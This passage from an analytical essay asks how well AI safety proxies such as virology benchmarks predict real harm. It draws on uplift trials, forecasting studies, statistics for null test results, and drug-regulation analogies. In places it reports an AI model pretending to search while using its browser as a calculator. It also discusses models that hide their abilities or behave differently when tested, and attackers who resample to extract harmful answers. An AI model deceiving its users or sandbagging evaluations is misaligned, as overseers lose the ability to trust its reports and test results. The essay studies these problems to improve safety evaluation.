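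Suppose AI doubled a novice's chance of success, from 5% to 10%. Groups of this size would on average produce about four completions without AI and eight with it, but a group with a true success rate of 10% would still produce four or fewer about one time in ten. If AI instead made no difference and everyone had a 6% chance, four and five completions would be almost exactly what one would expect. The data fit the second case better, but they don't exclude the first. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the two success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so AI might have cut the success rate by three-quarters or more than doubled it.

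The researchers had planned for much higher success rates, 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it, which would have meant about 14 and 31 completions. At the internet group's actual success rate, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling.

Hong and colleagues also fitted a statistical model that combined all five tasks and allowed for differences in skill between participants. The estimated uplift for a "typical" single task was 1.42-fold, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. (The upper limit matches the earlier one by coincidence.) For the three core tasks together, the estimate was 1.32-fold, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35 and a 78% probability that AI helped at all. The researchers chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the comparison they had registered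 in advance.

How reassuring this is depends on how much uplift one is worried about. Vaccaro and colleagues gave a fivefold uplift as an example of the smallest that would be a safety concern. The trial is good evidence against an average effect that large from mid-2025 models, but much weaker evidence against a doubling.

### Bad advice or inexperienced hands?

There are two popular explanations for the gap between benchmark scores and laboratory results. One is that biology depends on tacit knowledge, which people acquire by doing the work and which a chatbot can't easily convey in text. The other is that the models weren't good enough yet, in which case the gap could close quickly.

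Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, give some support to the second. Their team, from the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the research institute RAND, reviewed the participants' conversations with the models and their laboratory notebooks. One core task began with a planning step that could be done entirely on a computer, where one would expect AI to be most useful. In the trial's records, 56 people in the AI group appeared to have got this step right, but the notebooks showed that only 29 had a workable plan by their last attempt. Those without one had often received wrong advice from a model.

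Twelve people completed the task, which is 21% of the 56 but 41% of the 29 who planned correctly, so hands-on work may have been less of a barrier than it first appeared. The 41% is an upper estimate, though, because people who planned correctly despite bad advice were probably more able than the rest, who might have failed at the bench even with a perfect plan.

Rodriguez and colleagues also found that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes and cope better with badly worded questions. They expect a new trial could find more uplift. That is reasonable, but these are improvements in the model, and the original trial showed that people don't always benefit from what a model knows. Repeating the trial would test the prediction directly. According to the essay for METR, the first trial cost $1.9 million, which is in the same range as building a leading biology benchmark. Its author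 considers staff the bigger obstacle, since the trial took the full attention of four people for over a year.

### Similar models, at a desk

Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, tested what novices could do with AI without doing any lab work. The team, mostly from the AI data company Scale AI and SecureBio, took questions and computing tasks from eight benchmarks and gave participants up to 13 hours for the longest. Participants used many of the same models as those in Active Site's study, including o3 and Claude Opus 4.

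The headline result is that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). The paper labels that interval as an odds ratio, which compares the odds of a right answer, meaning the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong. Odds ratios slightly exaggerate differences in accuracy. After statistical adjustment, accuracy rose from about 5% to just over 17%, so people with AI still got roughly three and a half times as many answers right, a very large effect.

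It is less clear which grade this evidence deserves, because the study combined two groups of people:

- **47 people with science or engineering backgrounds** did the long computing tasks. The researchers randomly assigned each of them to work with or without AI.
- **10 people from other backgrounds** answered the questions in the other six benchmarks. They alternated between having AI and not having it, in a fixed order.

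On the Virology Capabilities Test, where o3 beat the experts, the ten people who alternated scored 28% with AI and 5% without it. Alternating helps because each person serves as their own comparison, but a predictable sequence is not random assignment. The randomised results were mixed. On part of one computing benchmark, people scored 78% with AI and 17% without. On a long virology design problem, they scored 53% with AI and 58% without, a difference that could easily be chance. The researchers suspect this happened because they had given everyone the key scientific paper, and they had also accidentally left out part of the instructions.

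Graders could reasonably put this study in the top category because some of it was randomised, or lower because most of the benchmarks weren't. None of the four categories covers controlled experiments without random assignment, although that design is common.

The study is also limited because its outcome is a test score, although testing people who use AI to answer exam questions is closer to real misuse than testing a model alone. Even on this outcome, the models' own scores overstated how well people did with their help. On one molecular biology benchmark, the best model scored 49% by itself, while novices using AI scored 25%. Bean and colleagues found the same pattern with medical advice.

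The two studies show that a result obtained at a computer can fail to hold in a laboratory. With an overlapping set of models, novices did several times better on computer-based tasks but not detectably better on laboratory tasks. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) suggests that uplift may be substantially greater for digital analysis than for physical work. The two intervals only just fail to overlap, but they should not be compared directly, because one is for a ratio of odds on exam questions and the other is for a ratio of success rates on laboratory tasks.

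### Smaller trials and other dangers

Some earlier evidence also pointed towards uplift in the laboratory, but it came from very small groups. Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues recruited ten employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory who had never worked in a wet lab for *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025). On a three-day task, three of the five people with OpenAI's o1 succeeded at the first attempt, compared with one of the five who had only the internet.

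This threefold uplift is very weak evidence that AI helped. If AI made no difference and four of the ten were going to succeed anyway, random assignment would put at least three of those four in the AI group about a quarter of the time. Staff also helped people who got stuck. The paper reports three successes in the control group after a second attempt, but its description of the two attempts accounts for only two.

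Romero-Severson and colleagues think that statistical significance is the wrong goal for such studies, because people and circumstances vary too much. They would rather record in detail where AI helps and where it misleads. The reanalysis of Active Site's transcripts is a good argument for this, since it explained something the success rates could not. But developers can't use a description of how AI helped five people to estimate how much it would help a larger group. On the four-category ladder, this ten-person pilot counts as a randomised trial and would outrank most of the evidence from Scale AI and SecureBio.

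Anthropic's 2025 trial of Claude Opus 4 had people plan how to acquire a biological weapon, and found a 2.53-fold uplift. Zhang and colleagues list it among the evidence that led the company to apply stricter safeguards to that model, but criticize earlier uplift studies for having very few participants, sometimes only eight to ten. Anthropic's trial also tested only written plans, as did a larger RAND experiment with 2023 models that found no significant uplift.

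Amazon researchers ran a much bigger study of planning, *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026). They collected plans from 527 non-experts across chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear scenarios. One group worked with an unreleased AI model, another used ordinary internet tools, and a third started without the model and then revised their plans with it. Experts graded the plans without knowing which had involved AI.

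The study measured a common proxy, the quality of the model's instruction, alongside something closer to the outcome, the improvement in people's plans. The researchers had set a threshold for the proxy that at least 10% of sampled conversations should reach expert level. The model exceeded it in all four domains, with 19% to 69% of conversations at that level. But the researchers confirmed a material improvement in people's plans only in the radiological domain. In the chemical domain, the plans didn't improve enough to count as a material improvement, even though 69% of the instruction was at expert level, compared with 68% in the radiological domain. A developer who judged the danger by the quality of the model's answers would have rated the two domains about the same.

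Only one domain showed a material improvement, partly because the definition was strict. The gain had to be statistically significant and at least a tenth of the grading scale, both for people who planned from scratch and for people who revised plans. Chemical plans showed some improvement, but only in revision. Amazon then added safeguards and retested the model, which no longer exceeded the thresholds. Since nobody carried out a plan, the experts' estimates of whether one would work are also opinion.

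### What forecasters expected

Where a developer has no trial to rely on, it can ask experts. The Active Site trial offered a rare chance to find out how well that works, because the Forecasting Research Institute asked 77 people to predict the result. They comprised 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, report the median forecasts of how many novices would complete all three core tasks:

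| | Without AI | With AI | With AI ÷ without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% | 2.0 |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% | 1.3 |
| All 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% | 2.3 |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.8 |

All three groups overestimated the novices. The virologists, who knew the most about the work, were furthest off. They thought nearly a third of untrained people would succeed with the internet alone. The biosecurity experts' estimates fell between those of the other two groups.

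The last column, however, shows that the virologists came closer on uplift. Their two forecasts imply an uplift of 1.3, which happens to match the 1.32 that Hong and colleagues later estimated for the core tasks with their pooled model, while the superforecasters' forecasts imply that AI would double the success rate. This is weak evidence, because a ratio of two medians isn't a forecast that any individual made, and there were only 17 virologists. But it does show that which group forecast best depends on the question. Estimating how many people could make a virus requires the success rates themselves, while a developer assessing its own contribution needs the difference AI makes.

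The institute also asked forecasters how likely the outcome people care about was: a human-caused outbreak in 2028, accidental or deliberate, that kills at least 100,000 people or does $1 trillion of damage. The median estimate was 0.3%. After learning the trial's results, 65 of the forecasters answered again. Of these, 26 lowered their estimate, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it, and the median fell to 0.2%.

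The forecasters then considered a hypothetical new trial in which 25% of novices succeeded with AI and 5% without it, a fivefold uplift. Their median estimate for the outbreak rose to 0.7%, about double the original figure. If half the novices succeeded with AI, it rose to 1.3%.

These numbers are useful because they link a possible trial result to a change in risk before anyone knows the result. But the step from fivefold uplift to doubled risk is expert opinion, and would remain so even if Active Site ran a flawless trial and found exactly that uplift, because the trial would not measure how many people would attempt an attack. A developer that cited both steps and gave the whole argument the trial's grade would overstate the strength of its evidence.

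The forecasters' estimates of the outbreak risk are also open to doubt. The middle half of their first answers ranged from 0.005% to 1%, a factor of 200. The answers were much closer together in the second survey, but by then people had seen one another's forecasts as well as the trial results, so some may just have moved towards the group. How well people predicted the trial doesn't help much in judging their outbreak estimates either. The 15 who predicted it best had a median outbreak estimate of 0.18%, which is lower than the full sample's but not dramatically so, and nobody can yet check which figure is closer to the truth.

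Most forecasters still expected AI to help more in future. Their median prediction for the AI group was 7% for a repeat of the trial in 2026 and 11% for one in 2030. Those figures may be too low if newer models give much better advice, and Parry and colleagues note that benchmark scores have been rising faster than most forecasters expected.

### Programmers who thought they were faster

METR's 2025 trial of software developers allows a second comparison between forecasts and results, this time with expert participants. According to the summary reproduced in Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding*, 16 developers completed 246 tasks in software projects where they had an average of five years' experience, and METR randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI.

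Before the study, the developers predicted that AI would cut the time they needed by 24%. Economists predicted 39% and machine-learning experts 38%. Instead, the developers took 19% longer when they could use AI (95% confidence interval 2% to 40%). After finishing the study, they still believed that AI had saved them 20% of their time.

This result casts doubt on staff surveys like the one in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report. The developers were describing their own work, which they had just done, and still got the direction of the effect wrong.

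Experts overestimated AI in both comparisons, but two comparisons, both involving models from 2025, can't show that they always do. METR started a second developer experiment in August 2025, with more people and newer tools. METR (2026) reports that many more developers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI. If the people who benefit most from AI stay away, the trial will underestimate how much it helps.

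METR therefore regards the new data as unreliable. It thinks developers were probably getting more help from AI by early 2026, but it calls its data "only very weak evidence for the size of this increase" (quoted in Birchtree's *An update from the study that said devs were actually slower*). People have still circulated the claim that the follow-up found an 18% productivity boost, which the blog post *METR’s developer productivity research* warns against.

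In *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, the outside analyst TFD (2026) estimated a speed-up of 6% across the whole sample and 12% for tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially. The developers may therefore have had some idea of where AI would help, even if they were poor at judging how much. The largest apparent speed-up for a single developer was 25%, but the top result in a noisy comparison is usually due partly to luck.

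A trial of harmful uplift could lose its control group in the same way. In 2025, Active Site could still find people willing to work for eight weeks without AI, but it had to block AI tools on their devices and network. As people depend more on AI, a comparison group without it becomes more unusual.

One solution is to compare a newer AI model with an older one, rather than with no AI. In the pilot in METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), researchers randomly assigned people to one of two Anthropic models, Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. Everyone had eight hours of their own working time to make the same AI training code run faster. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times.

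This evidence comes from a single task, reported in an informal research note. But the design is better suited to validating a proxy than the older design, because it directly measures the difference in uplift between two models. It doesn't measure how much uplift the older model already provided, which is still needed for a threshold defined against a baseline without AI.

### Are novices the wrong people to test?

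Critics of the biology trials object that novices are the least worrying group. Someone with a biology degree starts much closer to being able to cause harm, can ask better questions, and is more likely to notice when a model is wrong. If AI makes anyone dangerous, it will probably be people with this training first. On this view, undergraduates' struggles with basic techniques are very weak evidence about the real risk, and a trial of novices would reveal the danger too late.

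Hong and colleagues accept part of this. They suggest that their results may differ from reports of AI helping trained researchers because novices lack the background to recognise bad answers. OpenAI's 2024 study of biological threat planning is consistent with that explanation. Its participants were 50 biologists with PhDs and 50 students. Access to GPT-4 raised the experts' accuracy scores by 0.88 on a ten-point scale and the students' by 0.25, but neither gain was statistically significant. In Anthropic's 2026 tests of Claude Mythos Preview, PhD-level biologists scored 0.64 out of 1 with AI and 0.37 with the internet alone, although the graders considered none of the plans fully workable.

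The Active Site trial found no link between experience and benefit, but it was poorly suited to detect one. It excluded anyone with more than two weeks of relevant laboratory work, so it could compare beginners only with slightly more experienced ones, and only on the cell-growing task.

The most direct reply to the critics is that undergraduates are close to the right people to test for some thresholds, including OpenAI's for known biological threats and Anthropic's lower one, because those thresholds are about people with little expertise. There are also far more novices than virologists, so even a small increase in what novices can do might matter. And expertise doesn't guarantee that AI will help, as METR's study of developers showed.

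The trial author writing for METR points out that experts are harder to recruit, that success is harder to define when the work is new, and that research with dangerous applications needs more oversight. These practical difficulties explain why researchers began with novices, but they aren't evidence that novices pose the greater risk. The author wants researchers to start piloting expert trials now.

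Even if everyone agreed to test novices, these trials would still estimate only the average effect on volunteers paid by the hour. An attacker may be far more determined than the average volunteer, and may spend months learning to get good answers out of a model. In the Active Site trial, 40% of the AI group never uploaded a picture to ask what had gone wrong. If AI greatly helped one person in a hundred and nobody else, a group of 77 might not include such a person, and even if it did, one extra success could not be distinguished from chance.

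The trial also made some things easier than they would be for an attacker, because participants had a working laboratory and all the materials, and they didn't have to join the separate tasks into one continuous process. So it may overstate what a novice could do alone and understate what AI could add for a skilled, patient user.

The choice of participants matters most for Anthropic's higher threshold, which concerns a well-funded team with recent PhDs. That undergraduates did not benefit from mid-2025 models is hardly evidence about such a team, whatever grade the trial receives. A developer could fairly cite the trial for the lower threshold, for models of that generation, but would need to test quite different people before making a similar claim about the higher one.

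## Can a proxy be validated when the harm is rare or has never happened?

Researchers could check the melanoma surrogate on a graph of past trials because some patients in those trials had died. Cancer researchers may wait years for enough deaths, but they eventually get an answer.

For a virology test, the matching graph would plot each model's score against the deaths from biological attacks that the model had made possible. If no model has yet contributed to such an attack, every point sits at zero, so the scores have no variation to explain and nobody can calculate an R². One catastrophe would add a single point above zero, which is far too little to validate the test, and researchers can't ethically cause more. Effective safeguards also prevent the attacks that would supply more data.

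Developers can instead validate a proxy against an observable intermediate outcome, as uplift trials do, but inferring harm from uplift would still depend on judgement.

Often developers have only null results, which are tests in which the harmful behaviour or dangerous capability did not appear.

### What does a clean test show?

Surgeons have a quick rule for estimating the maximum likely risk of a complication they have not yet seen. If it has not occurred in n operations, the risk could still be as high as about 3/n, with 95% confidence. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommend the rule for any n above 30.

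It follows from a short calculation. If the true risk is p per operation, the chance of n clean operations in a row is (1 − p)^n. The upper limit is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

Kaur applies this to AdvBench, a widely used set of 520 prompts designed to draw out harmful replies. A model that gives no harmful reply to any of them could still have a harm rate of up to 0.57%, or about 1 in 174. Lowering that limit to one in a million would take about three million prompts with no harmful reply. Even one in a million may not be low enough, because a model that answers a million queries a day would produce one harmful reply a day on average.

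Developers could report this limit with almost no extra work. But *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* reviewed 210 benchmarks and found that 79% reduce safety to pass-or-fail rates and that benchmarks typically give no confidence intervals.

The limit is an upper bound and should not be read as an estimate. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, which discusses drug side effects, warns that the rule can make an effect nobody has seen look more common than it is. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* argues that such "conservative" limits can backfire when people use them to make decisions, and that analysts should combine the data with other knowledge. A surgeon can do this by looking at similar operations, but for AI catastrophes, prior beliefs are the main thing in dispute. For example, the forecasters who followed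 the Active Site trial disagreed widely about the risk of an outbreak.

Another approach is to ask how much a clean result should change someone's mind. Kaur compares two possible harm rates, the second half as large as the first, and calculates a likelihood ratio:

likelihood ratio = chance of a clean result at the higher rate ÷ chance of a clean result at the lower rate

A likelihood ratio of 1 means the result is no evidence either way, and a ratio close to 0 is strong evidence for the lower rate. Suppose the two rates are 0.001 and 0.0005. The chance that all 520 prompts come back clean is 0.999^520, or 59%, at the higher rate and 0.9995^520, or 77%, at the lower one. The likelihood ratio is 0.59 ÷ 0.77, or about 0.77. Somebody who thought the two rates equally likely before the test would now give the higher one a probability of 44% instead of 50%.

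If the two rates are 1 in 100 and 1 in 200, the same clean result shifts the odds about 14-fold and lowers the probability of the higher rate from 50% to 7%.

| Higher rate (the lower is half of it) | Likelihood ratio after 520 clean prompts | Clean prompts needed to shift the odds tenfold |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.07 | 458 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.77 | 4,602 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.97 | 46,049 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.997 | 460,514 |

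How far the odds should shift depends on how much worse it would be to release an unsafe model than to delay a safe one. If it would be 100 times as bad, and the odds start out even, Kaur's rule requires a 100-fold shift. At a rate of 1 in 10,000, that takes 92,097 clean prompts.

These figures are optimistic because they assume the prompts are independent. Benchmark writers often produce many prompts from one template, and a model that refuses the first will probably refuse the rest. With 25 prompts per template and a correlation of 0.1 between their results, 520 prompts carry roughly as much information as 153 independent ones.

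The calculation also assumes that the test prompts represent what people will ask after release. Without that assumption, a clean test puts no limit on harm in real use. Kaur compared the wording of two benchmarks with 9,089 real user queries and found that benchmark prompts resembled one another about three times as closely as they resembled the real queries. That comparison covers ordinary users, and no large public collection of real attackers' prompts seems to exist.

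Attackers can also repeat a request many times. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, put 313 harmful requests to several small open models. One of them, Llama-3.1-8B, gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests when asked once. When the researchers sampled 10,000 answers to each request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of the requests.

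### Proving that a danger is absent

A drug company uses a surrogate to show that a benefit is present, so measuring carelessly or recruiting too few patients can hurt its case by hiding a real benefit. A developer that wants to place its model below a threshold has to show that a danger is absent, so careless testing helps its case. A model that gets a clumsy prompt, no tools and one attempt at each task will probably look safe, even if nobody is being dishonest.

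For any medical trial that reports no harms, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises asking how thoroughly the investigators looked for them, how many patients they followed, and for how long.

Barnett and Thiergart (2024) argue in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* that tests can establish a lower bound on what a model can do but never an upper bound. Completing a hacking task shows that a model can do it, but a model that fails might succeed with more training, better tools or different prompting, and testers have no principled way to know when they have got the best out of it. In the paper's example, GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited 5% of one type of software flaw in a benchmark. When another team gave the same model better tools and a better procedure, it exploited 71% at the first attempt and 100% with several attempts.

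That model is long out of date, but the effect isn't limited to it. *Frontier Lag* (2026) cites work by METR on certain agent tasks where the method testers used to draw out a capability mattered much more than the model version. *What Lies Beyond Perception* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion mathematically. A capable model can behave exactly like one that lacks the ability, so inferring from behaviour alone that the ability is missing requires assuming that the model is cooperating.

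The argument is right about proof, but it can easily be taken too far. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that gaps in testing create uncertainty but do not prove that a dangerous capability went undetected. If failed attempts counted as no evidence, no amount of testing could clear any model, even a harmless one.

Barnett and Thiergart accept a weaker standard for misuse. Testers need to find everything an attacker could get a model to do, rather than everything the model could do. A developer has some advantages over attackers, since it can test a version without safety training and can train the model specifically for the dangerous task. But it loses these advantages if somebody steals the model or if it publishes the weights (the numbers that make up the model), because attackers can then do the same things and have more time to do them. Barnett and Thiergart doubt that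 current testing meets even this standard.

Two papers propose partial remedies. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026) recommends small tests in which people step in when a model gets stuck on something irrelevant, such as a CAPTCHA or a broken server. These come closer to measuring the most a model can do, although repeating them hundreds of times is impractical. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026) recommends that developers publish each capability result as a lower bound, along with the test conditions. Readers could then see how hard the developer had tried to draw out the capability, though the test itself would be no better.

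### How drug regulators test for a rare, fatal side effect

Medicine has at least one proxy with the burden reversed in the same way. Some drugs for conditions unrelated to the heart occasionally trigger torsade de pointes, a heart rhythm disturbance that can kill. Cases very rarely appear in trials, so regulators look at the QT interval, a part of the heartbeat that is measured on an electrocardiogram and that these drugs lengthen.

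Under FDA's *Clinical Evaluation of QT/QTc Interval Prolongation and Proarrhythmic Potential for Non-Antiarrhythmic Drugs* (2005), a company whose drug produces suspicious electrocardiograms cannot dismiss the risk by pointing out that nobody in its trials had the arrhythmia. To get a clean result, it has to show that the upper end of the confidence interval for the average lengthening of the QT interval is below 10 milliseconds. A company that runs a small, noisy study gets a wide confidence interval and fails.

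The FDA also wants evidence that the study could have detected a problem. Some volunteers should take a positive control, a drug already known to lengthen the interval by about 5 milliseconds. If the investigators can't see that effect, their failure to see one from the new drug means little. Where it is safe, the company should also test doses well above those that patients will take. If it doesn't test adequately, the FDA may delay or refuse approval for that reason alone.

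Ji, Johannesen and Garnett (2025), in *FDA's insights*, report that no drug has left the US market because of this arrhythmia since the rules took effect. The rules may not be the only reason, because companies have also become better at avoiding the molecules that cause it. Some scientists worry that companies now abandon promising drugs unnecessarily.

AI developers could copy most of this procedure, but not the history behind it. Regulators know that the QT interval matters because patients developed the arrhythmia on several earlier drugs, which were withdrawn or restricted. Such cases allowed the FDA to say that drugs lengthening the interval by more than 20 milliseconds are substantially more likely to be dangerous, while those lengthening it by 5 milliseconds or less do not appear to cause the arrhythmia. Even then, the FDA could not tell whether the smaller effect was harmless or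 its risk was too small to detect.

A later, better test also lets researchers measure how often an earlier one misses a problem. *Modelling of clinical TQT studies outcomes from preclinical cardiovascular safety pharmacology studies* describes an analysis of 43 drugs that lengthened the QT interval in people. Laboratory and animal studies had shown no sign of the problem for 28 of them (65%), although other reviews had found that results in animals and humans usually agree. AI developers could measure how often their early screening tests miss a capability by checking them against more thorough tests, but they have no comparable test for whether a capability leads to catastrophe.

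### Tests that separate safe models from unsafe ones

A positive control would also help testers judge how much evidence a null result provides. A benchmark is weak evidence about rare harms because safe and unsafe models both pass nearly every prompt. Kaur shows that choosing a test on which safe and unsafe models behave differently helps far more than adding prompts.

Suppose a team of skilled attackers would break 90% of unsafe models and only 10% of safe ones. If the team fails, the likelihood ratio is 0.1 ÷ 0.9, or 0.11. That one failure is as strong evidence of safety as about 4,400 clean prompts from a benchmark comparing rates of 0.001 and 0.0005. But if the team would also break 85% of safe models, five independent failed campaigns are weaker evidence than one failure by the first team, so a high success rate for the attackers doesn't guarantee a good test.

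These percentages are invented to show the principle. To get real ones, a developer would run the same attack on a model known to have the dangerous capability and record how often the testers find it. Kaur writes that laboratories routinely build such models but almost never report this figure. The success rate against safe models is harder to estimate, because somebody first has to establish that a model is safe. Testers also have to count a hundred prompts as a single trial if an expert adjusted each one based on the last.

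This is probably the best available answer to the claim that tests can't set an upper bound on a model's capabilities. It lets evaluators report a negative result along with how often the test finds the capability when it is present, here nine times in ten. That rate applies to a new model only if the model resembles the control, and one that deliberately hides its abilities would not.

### Learning from smaller harms

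Common failures can be counted, so developers might extrapolate from them to rare ones. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, did this with requests for help in making dangerous chemicals and biological substances. They measured how likely each request was to produce the harmful information, then used the riskiest requests in a small sample to predict the highest such probability in a larger sample. When they extrapolated from 900 requests to 90,000, 86% of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true figure. Angell and colleagues can use only 500 samples to estimate the chance of a harmful answer to a given request when that chance is about 1 in 10,000.

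Both methods can estimate rates too low for simple counting to detect with the same amount of computation. But Jones and colleagues assume that the test requests come from the same source as the real ones. In most of their experiments, they also measured the probability of a particular answer or keyword instead of judging whether the instructions would work.

*Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) addresses failures that nobody has thought of, with a method that puts an upper limit on the chance that the next session will contain a new type of failure. The developer can check the limit repeatedly and stop testing once it is low enough, whereas doing this with an ordinary confidence interval would make the result look better than it is. But the method doesn't weigh types of failure by severity, so even when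 the limit is 1%, the new failure could be a trivial bug or a disaster.

OpenAI's simulated deployments can be checked against real traffic when a harm is frequent, but this is harder when it is rare. The simulation underestimated "calculator hacking" 21-fold. In this misbehaviour, a model uses its web browser as a calculator while pretending to search. OpenAI discovered the error because the behaviour appeared in real traffic after release. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that a catastrophic failure occurring once in 10 million conversations would be unlikely to appear in a simulation of 1 million. If the conversations are independent, the chance of missing it is about 90%. They suggest deliberately sampling riskier conversations and correcting for this afterwards, which would help with rare versions of familiar problems but do little for a danger that arises only when a model gains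 an ability its predecessors lacked.

A lesser harm is also informative about a greater one only if the two have similar causes. A model's record on calculator hacking is very weak evidence of whether it could help someone make a virus. Records of small cyberattacks are probably more useful for predicting large ones, since the attackers use some of the same skills. But a group that wants ransom money may behave quite differently from one that wants to shut down a power grid.

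### Are rare diseases a precedent?

NICE may accept weaker support for a surrogate when a disease is rare, and the FDA accepts a less rigorous QT study when a full one would be impractical or unethical. Of the 424 QT reports that the FDA reviewed between 2016 and 2024, 27% used this alternative. Of these, 79% concerned cancer drugs, which are often too toxic to give to healthy volunteers, and 2% concerned rare kidney diseases.

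The alternative usually has no placebo group and no positive control, and the FDA draws a weaker conclusion from it. As Ji and colleagues explain, a good result means the drug is unlikely to lengthen the interval by 20 milliseconds or more, but a smaller effect remains possible. A company can strengthen the conclusion with sufficiently sensitive laboratory and animal studies. When a test is too small to rule out a moderate uplift, AI developers could likewise claim only that it rules out a large one.

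The precedent is a poor reason, though, to accept weak evidence about catastrophes. Regulators make allowances for rare diseases because trials are hard to run and the patients may have no other treatment. The people who take the risk are mostly the people who stand to benefit, and if the drug is useless or harmful, the damage is limited to a small group whose doctors can monitor them. A biological attack would mostly harm people who had no say in the model's release. The rarity of such attacks makes evidence harder to get but doesn't reduce the harm a mistake would cause.

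## What happens when the model changes, is trained on the test or notices it?

Suppose researchers had run enough uplift trials to show that a virology score predicts how much a model helps novices. A developer would want to apply this result to its next model, but the relationship could fail if that model has new tools or more practised users, if the developer trained it on the test, or if it behaves differently during a test.

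### Is a new model a new type of technology?

NICE can tie validation to a type of technology because medicine has drug classes. Interferon and pembrolizumab act on the immune system in different ways, so a company that uses evidence from one to support the other knows it has to justify doing so. AI has no agreed classes, so a developer could call every release a new technology or treat every chatbot since 2022 as the same one.

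Asking whether a change alters one of the steps between the score and the outcome is more useful than asking what the model is called.

**A new model.** Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes that misled Active Site's novices. If a virology test measures the kind of knowledge needed to avoid those mistakes, scores and uplift should rise together, and the old relationship between them may hold. It is less likely to hold if the new model helps in a way the test doesn't measure, for example by asking a novice for a daily photograph of the cells and spotting problems early.

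Better tools and a better procedure made GPT-4 Turbo much more successful at exploiting software flaws, without any change to the model itself. A relationship validated on the model without these additions would be weak evidence about the model with them.

Hong and colleagues gave all participants four hours of training in using AI before the trial. They found no clear sign that people with more previous AI experience benefited more or less from using AI (P = 0.12), though they could check this only on the cell-growing task. They call for further laboratory testing as models and users improve.

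Schultzberg's method for deciding when a product team can skip an experiment also requires the team's past changes and its next one to come from the same population of changes. Schultzberg calls this the strongest assumption in the paper. A team can make it believable by comparing prompt edits only with other prompt edits, but it is much harder to defend for a new generation of model.

### Eight months from first session to publication

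Active Site's participants started work on 26 June 2025 and finished on 22 August. Hong and colleagues published the results on 18 February 2026, 180 days later. Newer models were already appearing during the trial. Google's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* is dated 1 August, in the sixth week. The trial's newest data were 13 months old when *Gemini 4 Argon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) announced Google's next flagship model on 30 September 2026.

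Participants could also switch between models from the three companies, or use several at once. This was realistic, because an attacker could do the same. But it means the result is for a set of models, and it isn't obvious which model's benchmark score to plot against it.

Medical evidence also goes out of date, for instance as treatments given after a relapse improve. But pembrolizumab is still the molecule that NICE first appraised, whereas AI developers keep replacing the models that researchers tested.

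An obvious response is to give each grade an expiry date. If grades lasted one year from the end of data collection, Active Site's grade would have had six months left at publication and would have expired five weeks before Google announced Gemini 4 Argon. With a six-month limit, it would have expired within days of publication. With a three-year limit, a developer could cite a trial of o3 to support a model several generations newer.

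A test's age is also a poor guide to when it stops working. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026), a survey of 373 studies, cites an analysis of 60 widely used benchmarks that found 29 to be highly saturated, meaning that the best models' scores were so close that the test barely separated them. This was true of 54.5% of the benchmarks more than five years old, but also of 42.9% of those less than two years old. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* lists five popular benchmarks that gained successors within two years. If the best scores are already near the maximum, a more dangerous model has almost no room to score higher, so the test can't support a threshold, however well it once predicted uplift.

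It would be better to tie expiry to events: a new generation of model, new tools, scores that have bunched together, or a change in training that exposes the model to the test. This would require three things from developers:

1. **An exact record of what the researchers tested,** including the model version, its tools and safeguards, and how much practice the users had. Ulurmak and Kurban call for "version-locked" evaluation for similar reasons.
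2. **A cheaper repeat.** METR's pilot, which compared people using an older and a newer Anthropic model on one task, is a possible design. Researchers would check whether the old relationship predicted the difference in uplift.
3. **A default.** If nobody repeats the test, the grade falls to whatever support remains, which will usually be a mechanism or an expert's opinion.

Null results should expire sooner than alarming ones. If a trial finds that a model greatly helps novices, a more capable successor without extra safeguards will probably help them at least as much, so the warning is still useful. But a finding of no detectable uplift, such as the one Active Site reported, becomes weaker evidence each time models improve or users get better at using them.

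### Training on the measure

A new model may break a relationship by accident, but optimisation puts direct pressure on it. Goodhart's law, which comes from economic policy, holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Ulurmak and Kurban use a classification by David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant, who distinguish four ways this can happen:

- **Regressional:** choosing the highest score partly means choosing the luckiest. A drug that does best in a small early trial will often do worse in a larger one.
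- **Extremal:** a relationship that holds over the usual range fails at extreme values. Pembrolizumab's appraisal ran this risk, because the drug's effect on relapse was larger than any in the 12 trials behind the formula.
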